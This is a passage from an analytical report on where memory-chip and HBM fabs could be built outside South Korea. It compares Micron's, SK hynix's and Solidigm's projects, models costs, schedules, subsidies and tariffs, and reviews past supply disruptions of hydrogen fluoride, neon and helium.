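| Power and water reach the first section | End of 2028 |
| Builders finish two fabs | End of 2029 |
| Volume production begins | June 2030 |

The air base is still on the land. The industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, expects the outline of its relocation to become clear between the end of 2026 and 2027. To save time, the government may designate a first section of 2.08 million square metres, a quarter of the site, and let construction begin on parts of the land before the base moves.

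The last step looks especially short. Even if DRAM takes a little less than the 26 weeks that Tyrwhitt Jones gives for a leading chip, wafers started at the end of 2029 would barely be ready by June 2030, and engineers would have almost no time to improve yields. The companies could meet the target by installing machines before the buildings are complete, or by counting the first few wafers as volume production.

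SK hynix chose its Yongin site in 2019 and began building the first fab there in 2025, after delays that included a dispute with a neighbouring city over water. The south-western plan allows much less time for the same preparations, and the air force still uses the land.

Political support is strong. 안 (2026), in *[2026 국감]정부, 반도체 생태계 확장 사활…메가프로젝트 입지 논란은 여전*, describes monthly meetings, led by the president, to clear obstacles over sites, power and water. Kim told parliament that no company had asked to withdraw and that the companies wanted to move as fast as possible. The argument over the location continued, and an opposition lawmaker complained that the government was rushing the project without publishing enough of its budget. Presidential meetings can speed up permits, but they can do little to shorten the time it takes to build a transmission line or a reservoir.

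The companies would also need staff to ramp up production. Both have thousands of experienced DRAM engineers a few hours away, which no foreign site can match. But SK hynix will be opening new fabs at Yongin in the same years and will want many of the same people.

Even though the fabs in this case would keep their approved Korean suppliers, engineers and legal system, the plan still depends on land, electricity and water that nobody has fully secured. A country hoping to attract a memory fab could start with land, electricity and water, because it can prepare them before any memory maker commits.

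Building memory fabs in Gwangju would do little for buyers who worry about depending on South Korea. The new fabs would keep running after a fire or flood near Seoul, but they would share a national grid and export rules with the existing ones.

### Micron's fabs in Japan and the United States

Micron makes its HBM without any Korean plant, which is the best evidence that wafer production can work outside South Korea. Its three main projects are useful to compare because the sites start with different amounts of experience.

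#### Hiroshima

Hiroshima starts with the most existing capability, including a working fab and experienced engineers. Micron acquired the fab, along with engineers who had made DRAM for years, when it bought Elpida, a bankrupt Japanese memory maker, in 2013. In Micron's *MU Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, managers said the company had installed the fab's first EUV scanner to make 1-gamma DRAM, Micron's most advanced type at the time, adding to the 1-gamma supply from Taiwan. They also said the scanner had gone from delivery to completed installation faster than any other EUV scanner in the world.

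A record installation is only a small part of a ramp, and the company's remarks didn't include the fab's wafer output. Still, Hiroshima shows that a maker can bring its newest process to a second country when the site already has trained staff, working utilities and nearby suppliers. It is much weaker evidence about a site that has none of these.

#### Idaho

Micron's headquarters and main research centre are in Boise, so the engineers who develop each new process will work beside the fabs that use it. The research on learning suggests that this should reduce the knowledge lost when a process moves from the laboratory to the factory. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, has cited the same benefit for the second Idaho fab.

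The first fab is slightly ahead of its earlier schedule. In September 2025, Micron expected the first wafers in the second half of 2027. Micron (2026), in *Micron Accelerates U.S. Investments, Pours First Concrete at New York Fab*, moved that date to mid-2027 and gave late 2028 for the second fab.

Those first wafers won't reach customers straight away. Tom's Hardware quoted Mehrotra in July 2025 as saying that customer qualification would follow. If qualification takes at least several months, Idaho will add little to the world's DRAM supply before 2028, and HBM made from its wafers will take longer because the stacks need their own approval.

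At first, any Idaho dies meant for HBM will also have to go to Taichung or Singapore for stacking. Mehrotra said that Micron would bring advanced packaging to the United States only after its American fabs were making enough DRAM wafers. Tom's Hardware expected Micron's first American-made HBM to be HBM5 or HBM6, one or two generations after HBM4.

Micron is bringing wafer production to the United States before stacking, while SK hynix is bringing only stacking. If both keep to their schedules, the country will have both stages by the end of 2029, but it still won't have a complete HBM supply chain because the stages belong to competitors. SK hynix is equipping its Indiana plant for its own dies and its own method of joining them. To stack Micron's dies, it would need new designs, new tests and Micron's cooperation.

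#### New York

Clay is the real test of a new location because Micron's nearest existing plant is several hundred kilometres away, in Virginia. The company broke ground in January 2026 and poured the first concrete in July, more than three months ahead of schedule. In slides for the county government, Micron (2026) projected the first wafer for around 2030.

Micron describes four fabs with 2.4 million square feet of cleanroom and an investment of more than $100 billion, but the slides show this happening over more than 20 years. Micron would spend about $20 billion by the end of the decade, a fifth of the total or less. In its July announcement, the company says it is accelerating its American investment, so the later fabs may come sooner than the slides suggest. It also refers to "up to" four fabs and says it will adjust its supply plans to the market.

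The evidence on utilities also suggests a project smaller than the four fabs in the headline. The present waterworks could serve only the first two, and the application for a larger wastewater permit covers only those two. The first fab seems likely, the second plausible, and the other two an option that Micron may or may not use.

Staffing is at an early stage. Micron expects to employ about 9,000 people at the site eventually. *Albany just ran its first wafers on a new chipmaking tool* (2026), a local news report, describes ten people training in Albany, about 200 kilometres away, for the kind of technician jobs the fab will need. Other programmes exist, and there are more than three years left to train more people. Experienced process engineers will be harder to find locally, and Micron will probably have to bring them from Boise, Taiwan and Japan.

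Micron's schedule in Idaho could make this easier or harder. If the Boise fabs open on time, the company will have American crews who have recently started up the same kind of line. If the fabs open late, the two sites will need the same experts at once.

#### Which supplies are moving with them

Micron plans to invest up to $3 billion in its American suppliers (*Micron Announces Up to $3 Billion Strategic Investment to Strengthen U.S. Semiconductor Ecosystem*, Micron, 2026). The plan includes $500 million in financing for GlobalWafers, a Taiwanese maker of silicon wafers with a plant in Sherman, Texas. The two companies also intend to sign a ten-year supply agreement, though the deal still needed final contracts and approvals when Micron announced it.

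Silicon wafers are among the easiest inputs to ship, so the deal makes more sense as protection against a supply disruption than as a way to shorten shipping. Much of the world's supply comes from Japan, where one earthquake could affect more than one supplier. Wafers from Texas would protect Micron against that, but they wouldn't help with the inputs that the New York site in Clay needs nearby. The announcement doesn't say how Micron will divide the other $2.5 billion, which could do more for Clay if some of it went to those inputs.

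#### How much this would change

Micron aims in the long term to make 40 percent of its DRAM in the United States, at the two Idaho fabs, the four in New York and the one in Virginia. If it met that goal and kept its 20.6 percent share of DRAM revenue, and if revenue were proportional to output, those fabs would make about 8 percent of the world's DRAM.

The effect on HBM can be estimated with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, counting by the country where the wafers come from. In the second quarter of 2026, after adjusting for rounding, South Korea's two makers had about 82 percent of HBM revenue and Micron had 18. If Micron's wafers came equally from Japan and Taiwan, the index was:

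82² + 9² + 9² = 6,886

Now suppose Micron moved 40 percent of its HBM wafers to the United States, took them equally from its other two countries, and kept the same market share:

82² + 7.2² + 5.4² + 5.4² ≈ 6,834

Even if Micron fully met its goal, the index would hardly change, and the world would remain almost as dependent on South Korea as before. But the US government would gain a domestic source of HBM wafers, which could matter a great deal in an emergency.

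A modest move by the market leader, SK hynix, would have a much larger effect. If it also made a fifth of its HBM wafers, about 10 percent of the market, in Japan, South Korea's share would fall to 72 percent, Japan's would rise to 15.4 percent, and the index would be about 5,502. SK hynix's and Samsung's choices matter more than Micron's for making HBM production less concentrated.

### Japan and Ohio: plans without a product

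SK hynix has shown interest in both Japan and the United States as places to make wafers, but it hasn't committed to either.

Chey Tae-won, chairman of the company's parent, SK Group, told the Asahi Shimbun in September 2026 that joint production with Kioxia, a Japanese memory maker, was "one option". He also mentioned joint research, shared supply chains and building a factory together, and said SK was looking for sites across Japan. Lee quotes him calling the country "a very attractive candidate".

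Japan would do well on the question about suppliers, since many Japanese plants already supply SK hynix. Lee adds that some regions have reliable power and water, which companies check first, according to an industry official. TSMC also has fabs in Kumamoto, but they would shorten the HBM supply line only if they made SK hynix's base dies.

The weak point is that a joint factory might produce no DRAM at all, because Kioxia makes NAND flash and has no DRAM business. If the factory did make DRAM, Kioxia's engineers could help run a large memory fab, but SK hynix would have to supply the process and the people who know it. Readers could therefore learn little about HBM from news of a Japanese memory fab until the companies named the product.

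The Ohio talks are at a similar stage. Intel, the American processor maker, has a large and long-delayed chip complex there. In July 2026 SK hynix formally denied that it was trying to buy the site (Wang, 2026, *Intel reportedly considers SK Hynix for Ohio fab partnership*). Two months later Reuters reported that the companies were discussing other arrangements, including a lease of part of the complex to SK hynix and a venture between SK hynix, Intel and large cloud companies that want a stable supply of memory (summarised in Jo, 2026, *SK hynix in talks with Intel over US memory production*). The July denial covered only a purchase, so it was consistent with both.

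The reported talks between SK hynix and Intel about making memory chips in the United States are exploratory, and the companies haven't decided what kind of memory the site would make. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix reportedly discussing US memory chip manufacturing with Intel* suggested that it could become the country's first HBM manufacturing plant. It might instead make ordinary DRAM, or make DRAM dies for HBM and send them to Indiana for stacking. The last option would matter most, because one company would then both make the dies and stack them in the same country.

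A partly built site could save SK hynix time on land, permits and utilities, which are the main obstacles in Gwangju. It would save less time inside the building, because Intel planned the complex for processors and a DRAM fab needs a different mix of machines, with more equipment for etching and coating tall capacitors. SK hynix would also have to send a large team of engineers while it was opening fabs at Yongin.

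The South Korean government could be another obstacle. Tom's Hardware reports concern that it might object to the investment because it had just announced a $520 billion plan to expand chipmaking at home. Chey has said that SK needs an American factory and should build one "if possible". So far, the only American project SK hynix has begun is the packaging plant in Indiana.

### Solidigm's dropped plan for New York

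Solidigm, SK hynix's American NAND flash subsidiary, planned to spend about $45 billion on two fabs in Marcy, New York, and the investment could eventually have reached $100 billion. On December 4, 2026, Reuters reported that the company had dropped the plan, in a story The Korea Times ran as *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026).

The project would have made NAND flash, which is a different kind of chip from HBM and needs a different production line, so its cancellation doesn't reduce the planned supply of HBM. The case is relevant because it shows that an announced project can be cancelled.

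Solidigm had made the New York fabs conditional on US permission to send American equipment to SK hynix's plant in Dalian, China, where higher output was supposed to help pay for the fabs. By December 4, Solidigm still didn't have the additional licences. One of Reuters' sources also blamed a slowdown in the NAND market. TrendForce reported that NAND prices fell across all product lines in November, ending a rally that began in late 2025, and it expected supply to exceed demand in 2027. Reuters doesn't make clear which cause mattered more. The two reinforced each other, because falling prices made it harder to fund the fabs from existing sales just as the extra output from Dalian failed to arrive.

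The five questions about the site wouldn't have revealed this problem. Marcy could have had enough water, power and engineers, and the plan would still have depended on a decision about a factory in China. Anyone assessing a project should also ask what else has to happen before the company will build, and who decides whether it happens.

The commitment in New York was small compared with the sums in the news. Solidigm had an option to lease the land but no obligation to do so, and it ended that agreement. China Money Network's *SK Hynix Drops $45 Billion New York Chip Factory Plans* (2026) quotes the county executive, Anthony Picente, saying that Solidigm "couldn't get everything they needed in place" to commit to this site or any other. He mentioned the licences and a federal tax credit that was due to expire at the end of the year.

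Solidigm now says that it is exploring possible locations around the world and has made no decision. The plan had sounded firmer only weeks earlier, in October, when the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Solidigm confirms plans to build a fab in the US* mentioned both the fab and the company's decision to abandon its share offering.

The loss may still affect Micron's project. Marcy is about 70 kilometres east of Clay, and NAND fabs use many of the same acids, gases and cleaning services as DRAM fabs. A supplier that needed two or three large customers to justify a plant in upstate New York could have counted Solidigm among them. It now has to rely mainly on Micron, whose first fab there won't produce wafers until around 2030.

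## Estimating what a new location costs and how long it takes

A site with enough power, water and engineers can still lose to one where production is cheaper or can start sooner. Announced budgets are a poor guide to the difference in cost. SiliconANGLE's *SK hynix approves $38B+ investment in two new memory fabs* (2026) puts the cost of SK hynix's second Yongin fab at about $25 billion. *Chey Tae-won* (Seong, 2026) reports that Micron is spending $50 billion on two fabs in Boise, or $25 billion each. The two budgets may not cover the same things, so a fair comparison has to estimate the cost of the same fab in both places.

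### What a fab spends its money on

In June 2026 the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, compared identical fabs in Taiwan, mainland China, Germany and the United States. Each would make 400,000 wafers a year of 28-nanometre logic chips, an older type of processor. The table shows the average cost of a wafer over the life of the Taiwanese fab, before subsidies.

| Cost | Share in Taiwan | How it differs by country |
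|---|---|---|
| Tools | About 35% | Very little |
| Materials | 25% | Very little |
| Construction | 10–15% | At least twice as high in the US and Europe |
| Electricity, water and other utilities | 10–15% | Power about 40% cheaper in the US, energy 30% dearer in Germany |
| Labour | Under 10% | Much higher in the US and Germany |
| Maintenance | The rest | Partly follows labour costs |

Tools and materials make up about 60 percent of a fab's cost, and their prices are similar everywhere because a small number of companies supply the whole world. Labour accounts for about half of the cost gap between Taiwan and the United States, and construction accounts for another 30 to 40 percent. Cheap American electricity offsets some of the gap.

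If doubling the construction cost adds 10 to 15 percent to the cost of a wafer, and that increase is 30 to 40 percent of the cost gap between American and Taiwanese wafers, then an American wafer costs roughly 25 to 50 percent more than a Taiwanese one.

Taxes add less to the cost than wages or construction. The Boston Consulting Group estimated in 2023 that state and local taxes would make up 1 to 3 percent of the ten-year cost of an advanced logic fab in the United States. Subsidies are much larger, but they vary so much between projects that McKinsey left them out of its main comparison.

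A DRAM fab needs more expensive tools than a 28-nanometre logic fab, including EUV scanners, so tools probably make up a larger share of the total cost and location matters somewhat less.

### The best published comparison for memory

The most detailed public comparison of memory fabs is now six years old. Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues (2020), in *Government Incentives and US Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, calculated the cost of owning a fab for ten years:

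Ten-year cost = initial investment + ten years of operating costs − government incentives

The study's memory fab processes 100,000 wafers a month and employs about 6,000 people. Averaged across countries, it costs $20 billion to build and equip and $18 billion to run for ten years, and governments give back $6 billion to $13 billion. With the American cost set at 100, the cost was 99 in Japan, 81 in South Korea, 79 in Singapore, and 66 to 73 in China. The American fab therefore cost about 23 percent more than the South Korean one (100 ÷ 81). The study's better-known figure of 30 percent is rounded and covers several kinds of fab.

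The model fab makes NAND flash, not DRAM. The two use many of the same tools and materials, so the result is a reasonable but rough starting point for DRAM.

The study's sponsor, the Semiconductor Industry Association, also had an interest in the result. The association, which produced the study with BCG, is the trade group for American chipmakers and wanted federal subsidies. The study attributed 40 to 70 percent of the cost gap to other governments' more generous incentives. It made no policy recommendations, but in its summary of the study (SIA, 2020), the association called on the United States to create "robust incentives" for chipmaking.

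The cost figures may still be right, but the part about incentives is out of date. If incentives explained 40 to 70 percent of the 19-point gap with South Korea, matching South Korea's incentives would have left a gap of 6 to 11 points. The United States has since introduced large subsidies, and South Korea has increased its own.

Newer work confirms that building costs vary more than production costs, but it covers only logic chips. TechPowerUp's *TSMC Arizona Operations Only 10% More Expensive Than Taiwanese Fab Operations* (2025) reports that, according to the research firm TechInsights, TSMC spends less than 10 percent more to process a wafer in Arizona than in Taiwan. This gap is much smaller than McKinsey's figures imply, perhaps because TSMC's Arizona fab makes much more advanced chips and spends a larger share of its money on tools.

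The studies also differ on labour costs. Varas and colleagues put American labour costs 40 percent above Taiwan's, while McKinsey's figures imply that labour costs per wafer more than double. A reasonable first estimate is that DRAM costs 10 to 30 percent more to make in the United States than in South Korea before subsidies. A company with its own wage and staffing data could narrow that range considerably.

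### What SK's chairman was comparing

In August 2026, SK Group chairman Chey Tae-won gave a much larger figure, telling CNBC that building a fab in South Korea costs about half as much as in the United States, according to 고 (2026), in *"두 배 비싸도 미국 팹"*. He was referring to a wafer fab, not a packaging plant. He blamed the price of land, power and water in the United States, and its demanding permits.

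Chey was comparing the cost of building a fab, not the cost of making a chip, and he probably left out the tools. Varas and colleagues found that tools take about half of the initial investment and cost much the same everywhere. If tools are half the cost of a Korean fab, an American fab could cost twice as much only if everything else cost three times as much. If Chey meant only the building and its utilities, his figure fits McKinsey's finding that construction without tools costs at least twice as much in the United States as in Taiwan.

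Doubling the construction cost has a modest effect on the total. Suppose an American memory fab costs $20 billion, of which $6 billion is construction, and $18 billion to run for ten years. If construction costs half as much in South Korea and everything else costs the same, the ten-year totals are:

- United States: $14 billion + $6 billion + $18 billion = $38 billion
- South Korea: $14 billion + $3 billion + $18 billion = $35 billion

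The American fab costs about 9 percent more, and higher wages would add to that.

Chey's estimate is plausible, but he was also negotiating, which gave him a reason to stress the expense. In the same interview, he said SK would be willing to invest if the infrastructure was available and the US government offered subsidies, according to Financial News' *Chey Tae-won Says He Is Reviewing Semiconductor Plant Construction* (2026).

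### From choosing a site to selling HBM

SK chairman Chey Tae-won has said a new fab takes at least three years to build, and can take more than five if the company starts from scratch (The Asia Business Daily's *Chairman Chey Tae-won of SK* (2026)). BCG estimates that adding to an existing site saves one to two years.

According to McKinsey, fabs in Taiwan and mainland China usually start production 12 to 16 months after construction begins, compared with 24 months for American and European projects. These times exclude design and permits.

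How much time permits add depends on whether the builder can start without them. McKinsey says they add only a few months, because a builder can obtain some of them while work on other parts of the fab continues. But Evertiq's *Micron to break ground on New York megafab* (2026) reports that Micron broke ground at Clay only after completing the environmental reviews and receiving its permits. That was more than three years after it announced the project.

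Permits also take about twice as long in the United States as in Taiwan, which sets a maximum time for some approvals, according to *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025). In South Korea, a supporter of a special law for chip projects told Financial News (2026) that the country's practice of taking each step in turn can stretch the process to ten years. In Kumamoto, Japan, the builders prepared the site and laid water and power lines during the environmental assessment, and finished in 22 months. The ten-year and 22-month periods may not start at the same point, but doing the steps together saves time.

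The table shows a hypothetical schedule for a new American site. It allows 24 months from the start of construction to the first wafers entering production, in line with McKinsey's figure. The other durations are assumptions. Spare time is how late a step can finish without delaying the approved HBM.

| Step | What must come first | Months after choosing the site | Spare time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and permits | Choice of site | 0–18 | None |
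| Power and water connections | Early design | 6–33 | 3 months |
| Construction up to a usable cleanroom | Permits | 18–36 | None |
| Tool orders and delivery | Permits | 18–33 | 3 months |
| Tool installation | Cleanroom, tools, power and water | 36–42 | None |
| First wafers, better yields and DRAM qualification | Installed tools | 42–57 | None |
| Construction of a stacking plant | Permits | 18–42 | 15 months |
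| Stacking trials and customer approval of the HBM | Qualified DRAM and a stacking plant | 57–66 | None |

It would take the maker five and a half years to get its HBM approved. It could save a few months by starting the stacking trials with early dies, before the DRAM process is fully qualified.

If the stacking plant is a year late, it opens in month 54 instead of month 42. The fab won't have qualified dies until month 57, so the HBM isn't delayed. If the tools are a year late, they arrive in month 45. The cleanroom is ready in month 36, so the whole project is nine months late. A one-year delay in permits delays the whole project by a year.

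Delays can overlap, so the total delay can be less than their sum. If the tools and the grid connection are both a year late, the project still loses only nine months. If the permits are already a year late, a one-year delay to the grid connection doesn't delay the project any further. A government that wants the fab sooner should therefore work on the step that is holding up the others, and check again which step that is after each change.

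Delays late in a project usually cost more than early ones. If a company has spent $20 billion on a finished fab and its financing costs 8 percent a year, leaving the fab idle for a year costs $1.6 billion in financing alone. A year's wait for permits, when the company has spent perhaps $200 million, costs $16 million. Either delay could also make the company miss a generation of HBM, which would probably cost more than the financing.

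Packaging plants take less time than fabs. SK hynix planned to start building P&T7, its stacking plant in Cheongju, in April 2026 and finish by the end of 2027, at a cost of about $13 billion (The Korea Times' *SK hynix confirms $13 bil. packaging fab construction in Cheongju* (2026)). Its much smaller plant in Indiana will take about three years, but that includes the time needed to reach volume production, while the Cheongju schedule covers only construction.

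### How subsidies change the decision

A grant or tax credit can offset much of the extra cost of building in a new place. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 created a tax credit for 25 percent of the cost of a fab and its tools, and Congress raised the rate to 35 percent in 2025. South Korea's equivalent credit was worth up to 25 percent when BCG reviewed it in 2023.

In the example above, the initial investment was $20 billion in the United States and $17 billion in South Korea. If the credits covered all of it, the companies would pay:

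- United States: $20 billion × 0.65 = $13 billion
- South Korea: $17 billion × 0.75 = $12.75 billion

Building would cost almost the same, though wages would still be higher at the American fab. This supports the claim by Micron executive Scott Gatzemeier in *US Fabs of the Future* (2023) that the new law and tax credit made American fabs cost-competitive. Micron benefits from both, so it isn't a neutral source.

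The American credit covers only projects that begin construction by the end of 2026. SK hynix has not chosen an American site for a wafer fab, so it will probably miss the deadline unless Congress extends it. Without the credit, the American fab in the example would cost $20 billion, compared with $12.75 billion in South Korea.

Direct grants are usually smaller. The U.S. Department of Commerce has awarded Micron up to $6.44 billion, about 3 percent of the $200 billion it said in 2025 it would invest in the United States. SK hynix can receive up to $458 million for its Indiana plant, about 11 percent of the cost, and a loan of up to $500 million, according to StorageReview.

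Japan relies more on grants. Lee reports that it plans to give Micron up to 500 billion yen, or about $3.2 billion, for its expansion in Hiroshima. In the 2020 comparison, a memory fab in Japan cost almost as much as one in the United States. If the Japanese fab cost about $32 billion over ten years, an extra $3.2 billion in grants would lower Japan's score from 99 to about 89 and close more than half of the gap with South Korea. The money should also buy more at Hiroshima's existing fab than at a new site.

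The form of a subsidy matters as well as its size. A construction grant pays for a fab even if its yields turn out to be poor. McKinsey prefers a clear payment for each wafer, because it encourages the company to start selling sooner. But a company paid only after production starts has to borrow more to build the fab and trust that a later government will keep paying.

### What a tariff threat can do

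The US administration has also threatened to make imports more expensive. At the groundbreaking for Micron's New York site in January 2026, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said of memory makers, "They can pay a 100% tariff, or they can build in America" (Bloomberg's *Lutnick Says Some Korean, Taiwanese Firms Risk 100% Chip Tariffs* (2026)). In September he was still promising tariffs, with exemptions for companies that build in the United States.

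A tariff can easily exceed the extra cost of producing memory in the United States, because it applies to the memory's price. At SK hynix's operating margin of 80 percent, $100 of sales costs the company about $20. If US production cost 23 percent more, the extra cost would be $4.60. A 5 percent tariff would add $5, and a 100 percent tariff would add $100. Tariffs would be a weaker reason to move production in a normal market. If prices fell until $100 of sales cost $90 to produce, moving production would add $20.70, and a 5 percent tariff would no longer justify it.

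There are several reasons why the threat may still fail to bring a fab:

- Most HBM enters the United States inside accelerators that companies have packaged in Taiwan or elsewhere. A tariff on separate memory chips would miss it, so the rules would have to count the chips inside finished products.
- While memory is scarce, makers could raise their prices to cover much of the tariff, or sell to customers elsewhere. American data centres would then pay for it.
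- A fab started from scratch at the end of 2026 might not have approved HBM until 2032, on the schedule above. The current presidential term ends in January 2029, so a company has to guess whether the tariff will last.
- The exemption may not require a wafer fab. If a packaging plant is enough, a company has little reason to build anything more expensive.

The exemptions were also still being negotiated. Washington offered Taiwan exemptions in exchange for investment and promised South Korea terms no less favourable than others receive, according to Bloomingbit's *100% tariff on semiconductors if they aren’t made in the US*. A Korean company that commits to a fab too early could lose some of its bargaining power.

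It is hard to tell how much the tariff threat has influenced SK hynix. TechNews's *有人施壓？* (2026) reported in July that SK was considering an American fab both to expand and to respond to trade pressure. Chey says the company is judging American sites on their own merits, according to The Korea Herald's *Chey Tae-won expects memory demand to far exceed supply through 2027*. During a shortage, the company has good reasons to look for new sites even without a tariff.

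### Lasting ecosystems or isolated plants

Supporters of these measures argue that the first fab is the most expensive. TechInsights' *TSMC'S True Cost* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that a first fab at a new site with an inexperienced workforce costs about one and a half times as much as usual. Later fabs can use the same roads, power lines, trained workers and local suppliers. A temporary subsidy could therefore start an industry that later continues without it.

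TSMC's site in Arizona partly supports this argument. In 2024, early yields there were about four percentage points higher than at the company's comparable fabs in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues point out that this was an easy test, because TSMC had already used the same process in Taiwan for more than two years and the first Arizona chips were mostly small. Still, the result shows that a good manufacturer can reach high yields abroad. TSMC has also shortened the time between the first and second phases of construction.

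The opposing argument is that governments pay for plants that still depend on suppliers elsewhere. TSMC's earlier American fab, WaferTech, began in Washington State in 1996. Patel and colleagues report that it took four years to run normally, and that its profit margins on identical products stayed 20 to 25 percent lower than in Taiwan. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, later called the American effort to bring chipmaking home "a very expensive exercise in futility".

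Even in Arizona, most of TSMC's raw material suppliers had not built plants by late 2025. In Taiwan, a TSMC executive has said, the company can get anything it needs within an hour. TSMC also runs its own gas systems in Taiwan, but the Arizona site uses an outside supplier, Linde. A fault at Linde sent impure gas into the Arizona fab and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars.

WaferTech was a single fab, which gave suppliers little reason to follow. TSMC is planning several fabs in Arizona, so its suppliers can expect much larger orders. A subsidy is more likely to create a local network of suppliers if it brings enough fabs to one area to support those that have to be close.

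Micron's American plan only partly meets that condition, because its Idaho and New York sites are more than 3,000 kilometres apart and can't share local suppliers. If Micron builds only the first two fabs in Clay, New York, each site will have just two new fabs, and some local suppliers may not have enough work.

SK hynix would face a similar problem with a single American wafer fab. Chey says that 600 to 700 companies supply a large memory fab with materials, chemicals and services, and that much of this network would have to move with it. A tariff exemption for SK hynix would not give its suppliers a reason to move, but a contract for a minimum quantity or a site shared with Micron might.

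## Planning for an interruption in supply

A fab built from scratch takes more than five years to deliver approved HBM, so it can't help with an interruption that begins next month. Memory makers have to get through such an interruption with stocks, other suppliers and lower consumption, as they have three times since 2019. None of those three interruptions is known to have stopped a large memory fab, but each left South Korean makers more dependent on some other country.

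### Japan's export controls in 2019

In July 2019, Japan tightened its controls on exports of three materials to South Korea: hydrogen fluoride, photoresist, and fluorinated polyimide, a plastic film used mainly in displays. Exporters needed a licence for each shipment, and officials would take about 90 days to review each application, according to The Star's *Japan invokes export controls against South Korea* (2019). Japan said South Korea was doing too little to stop the resale of sensitive goods. The two governments were also arguing over compensation for forced labour during the Second World War.

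*The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2023) compared Japan's exports of photoresist, hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimide to South Korea with its exports of other products and its exports to other countries. In 2018, Japan supplied 88 percent of South Korea's imports of photoresist, 32 percent of its hydrogen fluoride and 21 percent of its fluorinated polyimide. Yet only the exports of hydrogen fluoride fell, by 87.9 percent in value and 97.5 percent in weight.

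Value fell less than weight, so the average kilogram that still arrived was worth nearly five times as much as before. The most likely explanation is that cheaper grades stopped arriving while some of the purest acid still did.

Japan's export controls did not disrupt the supply of photoresist, because they covered only the type for EUV scanners, which memory makers were not yet using in volume production. In December 2019 Japan also began to allow three-year licences for some photoresist sales. South Korea bought 22.3 percent more photoresist from Japan in 2020 than in 2019.

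Chip production held up under Japan's export controls, and Makioka and Zhang found no clear change in South Korea's chip exports. A year after the controls began, Lee's *No Major Damage Reported... Ultimately, Both Countries Lose the Game* described higher costs from changing suppliers but no serious harm. Morita Chemical, one of the two main Japanese makers of high-purity hydrogen fluoride, resumed shipments to South Korea in January 2020, six months after the controls began (Asia Economy's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports... What's Behind It?*). A fab that bought only from Morita would have needed six months of stock or another approved supplier to keep running.

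South Korean companies used the time to replace Japanese acid with their own. Soulbrain doubled its capacity for high-purity liquid hydrogen fluoride, and SK Materials learned to make the high-purity gas, according to ETNews, a South Korean technology newspaper. South Korea imported $66.9 million of chip-grade hydrogen fluoride from Japan in 2018 (Asia Economy's *Due to the semiconductor boom... Japan's hydrofluoric acid imports increased again*). By 2020, those imports had dropped to $9.4 million. Japan agreed to lift the controls in March 2023, but its suppliers had already lost most of this business.

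The effort didn't cover everything South Korea buys from Japan. In September 2025, TrendForce's *Memory Giant, Fragile Link* cited a warning that SK hynix's HBM stacking still relied on materials and equipment from a few Japanese companies.

### Did South Korea swap Japan for China?

Trade data only partly support the common account that South Korea responded to the 2019 controls by buying from China, and so moved its dependence without reducing it. Borecraft's *Samsung and SK hynix face a hydrofluoric acid cost shock from China* (2026) gives this account. The table uses Makioka and Zhang's figures for 2018 and figures from OEC, a trade-data website, for 2022. Both sets of figures cover all grades of hydrogen fluoride.

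| Source of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| China | $145 million (63%) | $176 million (82%) |
| Japan | $73 million (32%) | $13 million (6%) |
| Elsewhere, mainly Taiwan | $10 million (5%) | $26 million (12%) |
| Total | $228 million | $215 million |

China was already the largest source by far before the dispute. Its share then rose by 19 percentage points, but its sales rose by only $31 million, about half of what Japan lost. Some of that increase may reflect higher prices.

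South Korea bought slightly less from China in the first full year after the controls. ETNews gives customs figures for a narrower category, in which total imports fell from $112.9 million in 2019 to $73 million in 2020. Imports from China fell by about $2.8 million, but China's share rose from roughly 51 percent to 75 percent because imports from Japan fell much faster.

South Korean purifiers import about 90 percent of their anhydrous hydrogen fluoride, the water-free raw material, from China, according to a Korean report cited in 每日经济新闻's *2分钟涨停！002407，3连板！这种关键材料，三星、SK海力士、台积电都在抢购* (2026). ETNews warned in November 2019 that China could become a bigger threat than Japan for this reason. It noted that Japanese purifiers import their raw material too, so some of the acid South Korea used to buy from Japan may also have started in China.

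South Korea therefore now purifies hydrogen fluoride itself but still depends on China for the raw materials. A dispute with Japan would now do much less damage to its supply, but a dispute with China could do more. Cost is one reason the country hasn't ended its dependence on China. The Korea Times' *Korean chipmakers' reliance on Chinese raw materials deepens* (2024) reports that the industry's use of Chinese raw materials grew again in 2023, and that industry officials worried about the risk but acknowledged the materials were cheap.

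### Ukrainian neon in 2022

Pre-EUV scanners print most of the layers in a DRAM chip, and the gas in their lasers is mostly neon. By common estimates, Ukraine purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Much of the crude neon came from Russian steelworks, which captured it while separating oxygen from air. The two largest Ukrainian purifiers, in Mariupol and Odesa, stopped operating within weeks of the invasion, and neon prices rose several-fold.

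Fabs kept running on their stocks while other suppliers expanded. Neon prices had jumped after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and laser makers had responded by designing systems that used less gas or recycled it, which also helped the fabs. SK hynix could also buy neon from TEMC, its Korean partner since 2018.

Much of the replacement gas came from China, which also has a huge steel industry. According to KED Global, a South Korean business news service, China's share of South Korea's imports of neon, krypton and xenon rose from 16.7 percent at the end of 2021 to 68.1 percent in the first seven months of 2022. The two periods differ in length, and the shares are by value, so price changes affect them, but these factors don't easily explain such a large increase.

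### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The third interruption continues. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February 2026, Iranian missiles and drones hit Ras Laffan, the gas complex where Qatar extracts its helium. Qatar stopped production and on March 2 declared force majeure, which released it from its delivery contracts (Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*). Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf. The world lost about 30 percent of its helium supply.

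#### Helium

South Korea was badly exposed because it had bought about 65 percent of its helium from Qatar in recent years, according to Technical Review Middle East's *Helium supply crisis hits semiconductor industry amid Hormuz blockade*. Surya Iyer, president of the American chipmaker Polar Semiconductor, says 40 to 50 percent of the machines in a fab use helium.

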